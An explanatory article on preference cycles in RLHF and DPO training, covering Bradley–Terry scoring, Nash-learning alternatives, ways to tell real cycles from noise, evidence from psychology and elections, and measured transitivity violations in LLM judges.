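# Whether intransitive preferences matter in practice for aligning language models

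## What are intransitive preferences, and why might they matter for training?

Preferences are transitive when a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are intransitive when that person prefers C to A instead, which creates a loop like the one in rock-paper-scissors. For language models, A, B and C are responses to the same prompt. Three or more responses form a preference cycle when each is preferred to the next and the last is preferred to the first.

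Cycles are relevant to alignment, the work of making a language model behave as people want, because developers do much of that work with comparisons. They collect judgments about which of two responses is better, turn the judgments into one score per response, and train the model to produce responses with high scores. Because scores rank responses in a single order, they must misrepresent at least one judgment in any cycle. Researchers disagree about whether this does enough harm to be worth fixing.

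### From comparisons to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The pipeline starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good answers. The model receives a prompt $x$ and writes two responses, and a human labeler marks the better one. A prompted language model or a trained preference model can replace the human. Whichever judge is used is called the preference oracle.

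Labelers compare responses on different scales. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, and a five-point scale on which labelers may answer "about the same". Nearly everyone then reduces the answer to a chosen and a rejected response, so a slight preference and a strong one usually get the same label in the training data.

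The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns these labels into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of a win:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A gap of zero means a coin flip, a gap of one means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of two means 88%. Developers estimate $r$ with a neural network, often the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They adjust it to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

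$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The result is a scalar reward model.

The language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, is the policy $\pi$. Developers train it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

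The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training started, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without this penalty, the policy could drift toward responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to maximize this objective.

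Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. The best policy has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels in the difference between two responses, so one can put the policy straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

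$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

DPO therefore drops the reward model and keeps the assumption. Each response still has one implicit score.

### Why one score rules out a cycle, and what else it rules out

For scores to reproduce the cycle A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, three gaps would have to be positive at once:

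$$r(A) - r(B) > 0, \qquad r(B) - r(C) > 0, \qquad r(C) - r(A) > 0.$$

$$\text{But } \big[r(A) - r(B)\big] + \big[r(B) - r(C)\big] + \big[r(C) - r(A)\big] = 0.$$

This limit applies to any scheme in which the higher score wins, not only to those that use the logistic function. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, also prove the converse: if the majority preferences contain no cycle and no pair of responses splits the raters exactly in half, there is a scalar score that agrees with every majority.

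"Transitive" can mean several things in this literature, and three conditions need keeping apart.

*No cycles in single judgments.* When one rater compares A with B, B with C and A with C, once each, the three verdicts don't form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A single lapse of attention can violate this condition.

*Weak stochastic transitivity* is a condition on probabilities, such as the share of raters who prefer A to B, or how often one judge (a language model prompted to compare responses) picks A over many repetitions. It requires that if A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) identifies it as the weakest condition that guarantees an overall ordering. When it fails across a population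 of raters, majority preferences contain a cycle.

*Additive log-odds.* Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals $r(A) - r(B)$, so log-odds have to add up along a chain:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} + \log \frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)} = \log \frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)}.$$

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits this derivation to Good (1955). In terms of odds, if A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, then A has to beat C four to one.

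| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Additive log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 80% | holds | holds |
| 67% | 67% | 70% | holds | fails |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fails |

Preferences can be transitive and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and this misfit can do harm of its own. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) constructs transitive games in which Elo, the chess rating system that uses the same formula, ranks the wrong player first. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A would win a vote against either rival. But if each pair is compared equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 55%. A Bradley–Terry fit has to match those totals, so it gives B the higher score.

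A scalar reward can rank the wrong response first even when the preference data contains no cycles. So when a model that scores pairs directly outperforms a scalar one, cycles are only one possible reason.

### Where cycles come from

The best-known source of intransitive preferences is disagreement between people. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C. One ranks them A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, which voting theorists have studied for more than two centuries.

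Disagreement among raters doesn't always produce a majority cycle. When Liu and colleagues simulated populations with random shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% had one. They also analyzed a model in which each response has a weight within fixed bounds, and at least three raters build their rankings from the top down, picking the next response with probability proportional to its weight. They prove that in this model, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

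The cycles in this theorem arise because a small panel of raters represents the population imperfectly, so they are not evidence that populations hold cyclic preferences. In the theorem's model, the chance that a rater places one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is again the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population's preferences contain no cycles. For any fixed set of responses with unequal weights, the panel's cycles would gradually disappear as the panel grew.

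A single rater can also produce a cycle by switching criteria between pairs. Suppose response A has 100 words and omits two relevant facts, B has 200 words and omits one, and C has 300 words and omits none. A rater who likes brevity and overlooks a difference of one fact picks A over B and B over C. But the rater notices the two-fact difference between A and C, and picks C. Psychologists have long asked whether people behave this way, and papers on language models usually cite Amos Tversky's 1969 article on the question.

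A language model that serves as judge may behave more like a committee than like one rater. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models which of two people a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. They explain this by proposing that the model mixes several orderings, each of which is consistent. Their general claim, however, rests on a statistical test for breaches of strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. Preferences can breach it without forming a cycle, as in the 55% and 95% example above.

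The most mundane source of cycles is random error. If a rater compares three equally good responses in pairs and picks each winner at random, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic. A quarter of such triples will therefore look cyclic even though the rater has no preference among the responses.

### The alternative to a score

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed to skip the score. They start from a general preference function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to $y'$. The only requirement is that the two directions sum to one:

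$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = 1 - P(y' \succ y \mid x).$$

Cycles are allowed. In practice a pairwise preference model, a network that reads both responses and outputs this probability, plays the part of $P$.

Without scores there is no longer a highest-scoring response to aim for, so training needs another target. One policy can still compete with another: draw a response from each and ask how often the first policy's response wins. Averaged over prompts, that gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The Nash policy does best against its own toughest opponent:

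$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Any policy ties with itself, so no opponent can beat the Nash policy more than half the time. In the Condorcet example, the Nash policy gives A, B and C with probability one third each, and every response wins exactly half its contests against that mixture. Liu and colleagues show that if one response beats every other more than half the time (a Condorcet winner), the Nash policy always gives that response, again assuming no exact ties. Munos and colleagues also define a version with KL penalties for moving away from the reference policy. Methods designed to find these policies, including Nash-MD, SPPO, DNO and INPO, are called game-theoretic methods.

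Getting a high average score and having a high chance of winning are different goals, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which restricting the available policies makes a different policy best for each goal, and they note that a KL penalty can act as a soft restriction of this kind. This is another way game-theoretic training can change the outcome even when preferences contain no cycles.

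### What would have to be true

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues against scalar rewards on the grounds that human preferences often follow cyclic patterns, which scalar models fundamentally cannot capture. In principle, a general preference function can represent everything a score can, as well as cycles. It requires more computation, since a model that reads responses in pairs needs on the order of $K^2$ evaluations to rank $K$ candidates. The claim that cycles occur often has less support. Huang and colleagues cite Tversky, work on voting, and Munos and colleagues, who leave open whether individuals have cyclic preferences and show by a constructed example that groups can.

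Practitioners who still use a scalar score acknowledge that preference cycles exist. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models and the pool of some 40 million preference pairs behind them, attributes cycles to near ties, subjective tasks and conflicts between groups of annotators. It labels roughly three quarters of the pairs as objective, and the cycles are concentrated in the rest. It treats the Bradley–Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for messy data and proposes cleaning the data as the remedy. One cleaning step keeps only pairs whose labels agree with a trusted reward model. If that model is scalar, the remaining pairs cannot contain a cycle, whatever the annotators preferred, so data cleaned this way can't be used to measure how common cycles were.

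For intransitivity to matter in practice, four things have to hold together:

1. The cycles are real. They have to exist in the underlying probabilities, where more raters or repeated judgments would not wash them out.
2. They occur among the best responses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. Training should settle on the fourth, and the ring beneath it is harmless.
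3. A scalar reward mishandles them. If each step of a cycle is a 51–49 split, a policy that settles on any one of the three responses loses almost nothing. The steps have to be steep enough for the choice to hurt.
4. The alternative does better, and does so because of the cycles. Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models both ways and declined to claim that either method was superior. One method had learned from a preference model and the other from a reward model, and a difference in the quality of those two models could account for the result.

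## How can a real cycle be told from noise?

A rater with a consistent ranking can still produce preference cycles if they sometimes pick the response they like less, so a cycle in a dataset is weak evidence of intransitive preferences by itself. To show that preferences are intransitive, a study must find either that cycles are more common than noise alone would make them, or that a particular cycle persists when raters judge the same pairs many times.

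Suppose a rater ranks three responses A > B > C and makes independent errors. Their three verdicts form a cycle if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or if all three go the other way:

$$P(\text{cycle}) = P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) + P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model the first two win rates fix the third, which gives these figures:

| A over B, and B over C | A over C | Chance of a cycle |
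|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 80% | 94% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

Choosing by coin flip produces cycles in 25% of triples on average, the most that any Bradley–Terry rater can produce. A rater who picks the better of two responses adjacent in quality 60% of the time produces almost as many.

At least one cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. If a coin flip decides every pair among $n$ responses, the chance of at least one cycle is $1 - n!/2^{n(n-1)/2}$, which is 62.5% for four responses and 88% for five. The share of prompts with a cycle therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many responses each prompt had.

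Asking the same question twice gives a rough baseline for noise. If a rater makes a mistake with probability $e$ on every pair, two judgments of the same pair disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. A triple looks cyclic with probability $e(1-e)$, which is half the disagreement rate. So if raters contradict themselves on 20% of repeated pairs, noise alone should make about 10% of triples cyclic.

Real errors are not equally likely on every pair, so the baseline can be too high or too low. It is too high for a Bradley–Terry rater who picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Averaged over the three pairs, this rater contradicts themselves on 25% of repeats. The baseline therefore predicts that 12.5% of triples will be cyclic, but the true figure is 7.5%. The baseline can be far too low when A and C are the hardest pair to separate. For example, if a rater always picks A over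 B and B over C, but picks A over C only 51% of the time, nearly half of their triples are cyclic even though their preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. A cycle rate above 25% therefore rules out Bradley–Terry but is still compatible with weak stochastic transitivity.

The same goes for the direction of the cycles. Log-odds add up under Bradley–Terry, so the two products in the formula above are equal and cycles should run both ways equally often. If one direction is clearly more common, Bradley–Terry is wrong, but the preferences can still be transitive. In the earlier 55% and 95% example, which follows a game by Bertrand and colleagues, A narrowly beats both rivals and the preferences are transitive, yet the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" turns up in 23.5% of triples and its reverse in 1.2%. Several economics experiments tested for intransitive preferences by checking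 whether a predicted cycle was more common than its reverse. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) criticises this practice.

### What it takes to establish one cycle

To show that a particular cycle among A, B and C is real, one needs repeated judgments of all three pairs and good evidence that A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time. This is a test of weak stochastic transitivity. The cycle is in one judge's choices if the repeated judgments all come from that judge, and in majority preferences if they come from many people.

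Such evidence is expensive. Suppose the true win rate in a pair is $p$, and one wants an 80% chance of detecting that it exceeds one half, with a 5% one-sided risk of a false alarm. The number of independent judgments needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

An 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate takes about 150 judgments of one pair. A 70% win rate needs fewer than 40, a 55% win rate more than 600, and a 51% win rate about 15,500. A cycle of three responses has three pairs, and all of them have to pass the test. If each has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all three do is only 51%. Raising that to 80% for a cycle of 60% win rates takes about 240 judgments per pair, or some 710 for three responses to a single prompt. Cycles with higher win rates take fewer judgments to detect, and they also matter most for training.

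Collecting a few votes per pair and looking for majority cycles doesn't reliably tell a real cycle from noise. When three responses are equally good and raters judge each pair independently, the sample majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time, whether each pair has 11 votes or 1,001. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that tests of weak stochastic transitivity can have extremely high false-alarm rates in small samples when choice probabilities are near one half.

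Counting cycles is also a poor way to measure how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a ranking of 102 items with one pair the wrong way round. That mistake creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart, but 100 if they are the top and bottom items.

### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this since 1969, when Amos Tversky reported that people choose intransitively between gambles. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. He expected people to overlook the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the big difference between the extremes and choose the better odds. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each of them chose between all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to keep them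 from remembering their answers. Tversky treated the majority of a person's 20 choices on each pair as that person's preference, and found violations of weak stochastic transitivity.

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne pointed out that the standard significance test doesn't apply to weak stochastic transitivity. This condition is a set of inequalities, and when the data break some of them, the best-fitting transitive model sits on the boundary of what the inequalities allow, so the usual chi-square distribution is wrong. With the right distribution, only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

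They go further and argue that even a genuine violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that a person has intransitive preferences. Their example is a professor who always meets her student at whichever of the places on offer is closest to where she is teaching. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the alumni center, the library and the coffee shop differently each day. Over many offers, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Her combined choices form a cycle, as in the Condorcet paradox, even though she follows the same rule every day.

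Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test something else: could the choices come from a person who always has some consistent ranking, but not always the same one? Any ranking of three options agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaged over rankings, the probabilities must satisfy

$$1 \le P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

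This condition is the triangle inequality. It can hold where weak stochastic transitivity fails, and the reverse, as the professor and a colleague of hers show:

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2.0 | fails | holds |
| Colleague | 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.1 | holds | fails |

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to Tversky's data, only one of his eight hand-picked participants failed it significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who chose 20 times between each pair of gambles. There were three types of gamble: updated versions of Tversky's, cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as movie rentals. This produced 54 sets of choices, one per student per type. The choice rates satisfied every inequality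 in 23 sets and violated the model significantly in only two, both from the same student. The researchers also reanalysed 107 earlier datasets that pooled choices across people and found four significant violations, about as many as expected by chance.

The same experiment shows that counting cycles is a poor way to tell a real cycle from noise. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's first choices, second choices and so on into 20 complete rounds of verdicts, which contain 200 triples. A student who flipped coins would average 50 cyclic triples. The two data sets that failed the test had 29 and 46, while those that passed had from 0 to 55.

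Preference cycles that matter for training can pass the triangle inequality, so these results do not show that such cycles are rare. A cycle in which each response beats the next 60% of the time has a sum of 1.8 and passes. So does every three-way cycle whose win rates average two thirds or less, however many judgments one collects. The inequality tests whether a person's preferences are ever inconsistent at a single moment. A reward model, however, fits one score per response to the overall win rates, and such scores cannot reproduce the professor's cycle or that of someone with truly circular tastes. (If developers knew which building she was in, they could fit separate scores for each building.) For training, weak stochastic transitivity is therefore the right condition to test.

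Even there, 20 choices per pair is a small sample. An ordinary one-sided test on a single pair would detect a 60% preference only about one time in eight. Regenwetter and colleagues report average power of 77% for their own test, but that average is over alternatives drawn uniformly from everything outside the model, including many drastic violations.

### Cycles that noise cannot easily explain

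*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) argues that choice rates alone can't distinguish a real cycle from noise. The professor violates weak stochastic transitivity without having intransitive preferences. Noise can also violate the triangle inequality, which requires the rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A to sum to at most 2. Someone with the fixed ranking A > B > C who errs 5% of the time on neighbouring options and 25% of the time on A versus C has a sum of 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15.

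Their solution is to use response times. People take longer over a choice when they are close to indifferent, and that is also when they make most errors, so errors tend to be slow. Let $F_A(t)$ be the share of the choices of A that took no longer than $t$, and $F_B(t)$ the same for B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues infer that a person prefers A to B only if

$$P(A \succ B)\,F_A(t) \;\ge\; P(B \succ A)\,F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

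If a person picked A at least as often as B before every possible deadline, then A provably ranks at least as high as B in any model where decisions take longer when the options are closer in value and noise averages out to zero. This is true however lopsided the noise is. If this method shows a preference at every step of a loop, and at least one of those preferences is strict, then no such model with transitive preferences fits the data.

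They applied this to two existing experiments with gambles. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each; in the second, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. On average, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21% of the potential cycles in the first experiment and 15% in the second. Using response times, they confirmed 19% of those violations as real in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest could be real or noise.

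This is the best evidence that some individuals have real cycles, though Alós-Ferrer and colleagues overstate it by calling it conclusive. Their theorem is about a person's true choice rates and response times, which an experiment can only estimate. In one of the cycles they confirm, a participant faced each of three pairs 20 times and chose in the direction of the cycle 65%, 90% and 60% of the time. The 60% is 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin flipped 20 times lands heads at least 12 times about a quarter of the time.

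The pattern they find most often is close to Tversky's original idea. People repeatedly give up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning. Eventually they accept a much worse chance in exchange for much more money, which takes them back to the gamble they started with. The rater in the previous section who ignored one missing fact but not two would behave the same way.

Specialists disagree about how to tell a real cycle from noise. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts Regenwetter and colleagues' approach, which assumes that a person draws a new ranking for every choice, with another method of analysis. Birnbaum's later work assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a session and that each pair has its own error rate. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists several attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment that didn't reproduce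 his pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications in which many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way their model predicted. It seems that some people choose cyclically between gambles designed to produce cycles, and that nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

### Majority cycles in elections

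The other source of cycles is disagreement between people who are each consistent. The evidence on this, from elections, is much clearer and suggests that such cycles are rare.

In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) studied surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 424,000 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings and used them to compare every pair of parties or candidates. They found no cycle that left a country without a Condorcet winner in the 212 parliamentary elections, and only one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for groups of voters that the survey had missed.

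Barbaro and Kurella also checked whether sampling error could have hidden cycles by drawing 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of these samples contained such a cycle. Adding random noise of up to about one point to every rating changed little. They also found four elections with a cycle lower down, among options that all lose to a Condorcet winner.

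Gehrlein (2006) surveyed the empirical studies and concluded that the Condorcet paradox has occurred in real elections but doesn't seem to be widespread. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a majority cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs, and presented it as the first known case in a large electorate. Barbaro and Kurella identify only two national elections in the literature before their own study that probably had a cycle: Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

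The likely reason is that voters don't rank parties at random. If every voter prefers parties closer to their own position on a single left–right scale, majority cycles are impossible. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that real electorates are close enough to this to avoid cycles most of the time. By contrast, about 6% of the random populations that Liu and colleagues simulated had a majority cycle.

The election study can't detect intransitive preferences in individuals, because respondents rate each party and one person's ratings can't form a cycle. A ballot also has only a handful of options, whereas a language model can write an enormous number of responses to one prompt. More options give more chances for a cycle, at least among the lower-ranked ones.

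### What carries over to judgments of text

Papers on game-theoretic training often lean on this older literature. For example, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, allow that individuals' preferences may be transitive, but cite a single 1954 article by Kenneth May for the claim that the preferences of populations often aren't. They are right that cycles in a population would be enough to cause problems for a scalar reward. But 253 elections produced almost no cycles, which is hard to reconcile with "often". Supporting the same claim about preferences over text would require data on text.

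Cycles may be more common for text than for gambles or elections, because responses vary in length, accuracy, tone, caution and format at once. This gives each rater more criteria to switch between and makes a population of raters less likely to line up along one dimension. But Tversky chose gambles that were hard to compare, while many pairs of responses contain one that is plainly better, which may make cycles rarer for text. The rates found in studies of gambles and elections therefore cannot be applied directly to language models.

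The statistical lessons apply more directly. One is that the number of cycles depends on who judges which pair. In the Condorcet example, there is never a cycle if one of the three raters judges all three pairs. If a rater is chosen at random for each pair, the three verdicts form a cycle a third of the time, since $(2/3)^3 + (1/3)^3 = 1/3$. Two datasets from the same population can therefore have very different cycle rates if they assign raters differently.

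Regenwetter and colleagues advise against forcing people to choose between options, because someone who is indifferent then has to pick at random. Preference data for language models usually has this problem, since it records only a winner and a loser, not ties.

A human labeler asked to compare the same two essays 150 times won't give independent answers, so a test on people needs many raters and measures majority preferences. A language model that serves as judge has no memory between calls, so developers can repeat the question 150 times at little cost. When the judge answers without reasoning first, they can sometimes read the probability of each verdict from the model's output. But the repetitions measure only that judge's preferences. If it has a bias toward long answers, all 150 verdicts will share the bias, and a cycle found this way may not exist among people.

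Some judges run with the randomness in their output switched off, so they give the same verdict every time. The noise formula doesn't apply to them, and any cycle they produce under a fixed prompt is real for that judge. The cycle may still depend on differences so slight that rewording the instructions would reverse one of the verdicts. Testing this requires varying things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the two responses, and counting how often the verdict changes.

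Response times could help identify real cycles in human labelers' judgments, if developers recorded them. Without them, and with only one or two judgments for most pairs, researchers can't tell whether an individual cycle is real. They can only pool many triples and compare the overall rate of cycles with a noise baseline, which has to come from repeated judgments or a fitted model.

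## How common are cycles in the comparisons used to train and judge language models?

Because of how developers collect them, most preference datasets for language models cannot contain a preference cycle, even if the raters' preferences are cyclic. There seems to be no published figure for how often human preferences over responses form cycles. Studies of language models used as judges report transitivity violations in 4% to 68% of cases, but these figures count different things. On a common scale, cycles probably make up between 0.25% and 6% of triples of responses, compared with 25% if coin flips decided each comparison.

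### Which datasets could show a cycle

A dataset can show a cycle only if it has at least three responses to the same prompt and raters have compared enough pairs of them, one pair at a time, to form a loop.

A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt can't show a cycle among responses to the same prompt. Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a popular dataset for training reward models, contains about 80,000 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Each vote on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, also covers one prompt and one pair.

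Rankings cover more responses per prompt but also rule out cycles within each ranking. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 training pairs, which can't form a cycle because they all come from the same order. If several labelers had ranked the same responses, their majority preferences could still have formed a cycle, as in the Condorcet paradox, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeler each.

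Numerical ratings also prevent cycles. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. In Nvidia's HelpSteer, people rated each response from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Developers turn these scores into comparisons by marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. Because scores put responses in a single order, a cycle could arise only if developers compared different pairs on different qualities.

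So a scalar reward model's good fit to one of these datasets is no evidence that people's preferences are transitive. A model that can represent cycles also can't learn any from these datasets, because they contain none.

### Human raters

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), the largest apparently relevant collection, combines 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions from three sources, but most of these preferences can't show whether people's preferences form cycles. Well over 90% come from SHP-2, a dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange threads in which nobody compared the answers in pairs. SHP-2 instead counts one comment as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Because scores and posting times each run in a single order, the inferred preferences can't form a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports how often three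 judges violate transitivity, but not how often people do.

Researchers can also pool the votes from Chatbot Arena and look for cycles among models, but such a cycle is neither necessary nor sufficient for cycles among responses to a single prompt. Suppose people rank three models A > B > C on coding prompts, B > C > A on essays and C > A > B on mathematics, and that each kind makes up a third of all prompts. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of prompts, although no single prompt has a cycle. A scalar reward model can represent these preferences because it scores responses to each prompt separately. Cycles on individual prompts can also cancel out in the average, leaving no cycle among the models.

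To measure cycles reliably, people would need to compare all three pairs in many triples of responses, with enough repetition to estimate the noise, which would be considerable. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an agreement rate of 65.7% between human annotators on open-ended tasks. If all the disagreement were random error, then by the previous section's rule of thumb (half the disagreement rate), about 17% of triples with one vote per pair would look cyclic even if nobody had cyclic preferences.

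Some indirect evidence about majorities comes from Chawla and colleagues, who explain a language model's inconsistent choices as a mixture of several rankings. They fitted the same kind of mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, the online experiment that supplied their runaway-car dilemmas, and found three rankings. One accounts for 59% of the comparisons and favors children and pregnant women. Another accounts for 26% and favors people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The remaining 15% follow a third pattern. A Condorcet cycle requires this kind of disagreement, but if 59% of people consistently followed one ranking, they would win every pairwise vote and the majority preferences would be transitive. Together with the near-absence of cycles in the election surveys, this gives some reason to expect that majority cycles are uncommon for responses too, though nobody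 seems to have checked.

### Judges, and what counts as a violation

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. They used the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval as prompts. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that rates a model by how often a judge prefers its responses to those of a fixed baseline model. The researchers chose groups of three models, and for each instruction the judge compared the three responses in pairs. Judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every comparison twice in each order and averaged the probabilities the judge gave each response.

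Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. These figures include contradictions that involve ties, although people often cite them as rates of cycles. The study treats any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Of the 14 intransitive patterns possible among three responses, only two are cycles. In another, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge with a consistent ranking would produce this pattern if it could detect large differences in quality but not small ones.

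The researchers also give the rates without the tie band, which count only cycles apart from the rare exact tie:

| Models whose responses the judge compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
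| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The apparent gap between the two judges mostly disappears. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depend so heavily on which response comes first that averaging over both orders leaves a large share of them close to 50%. As a result, the model produces many ties but few cycles.

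All these rates are far below chance. A judge that picked a winner at random in each comparison would produce cycles in 25% of triples. If it chose at random between a win, a tie and a loss, it would violate transitivity in 52% of them (14 of the 27 possible patterns).

### How much of this is position bias?

When GPT-4-Turbo is the judge, cycles are most common if the three models being compared are about equally good. In that group it produced 23 cycles, 22 of them on instructions where swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of its three verdicts. The other cycle was among the 217 instructions where all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap.

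Few cycles remain when the judge prefers the same response in both orders for every pair, but this doesn't prove that position bias causes the cycles. Order is most likely to decide the verdict when two responses are almost equally good, and any other source of noise would also produce cycles in such close comparisons.

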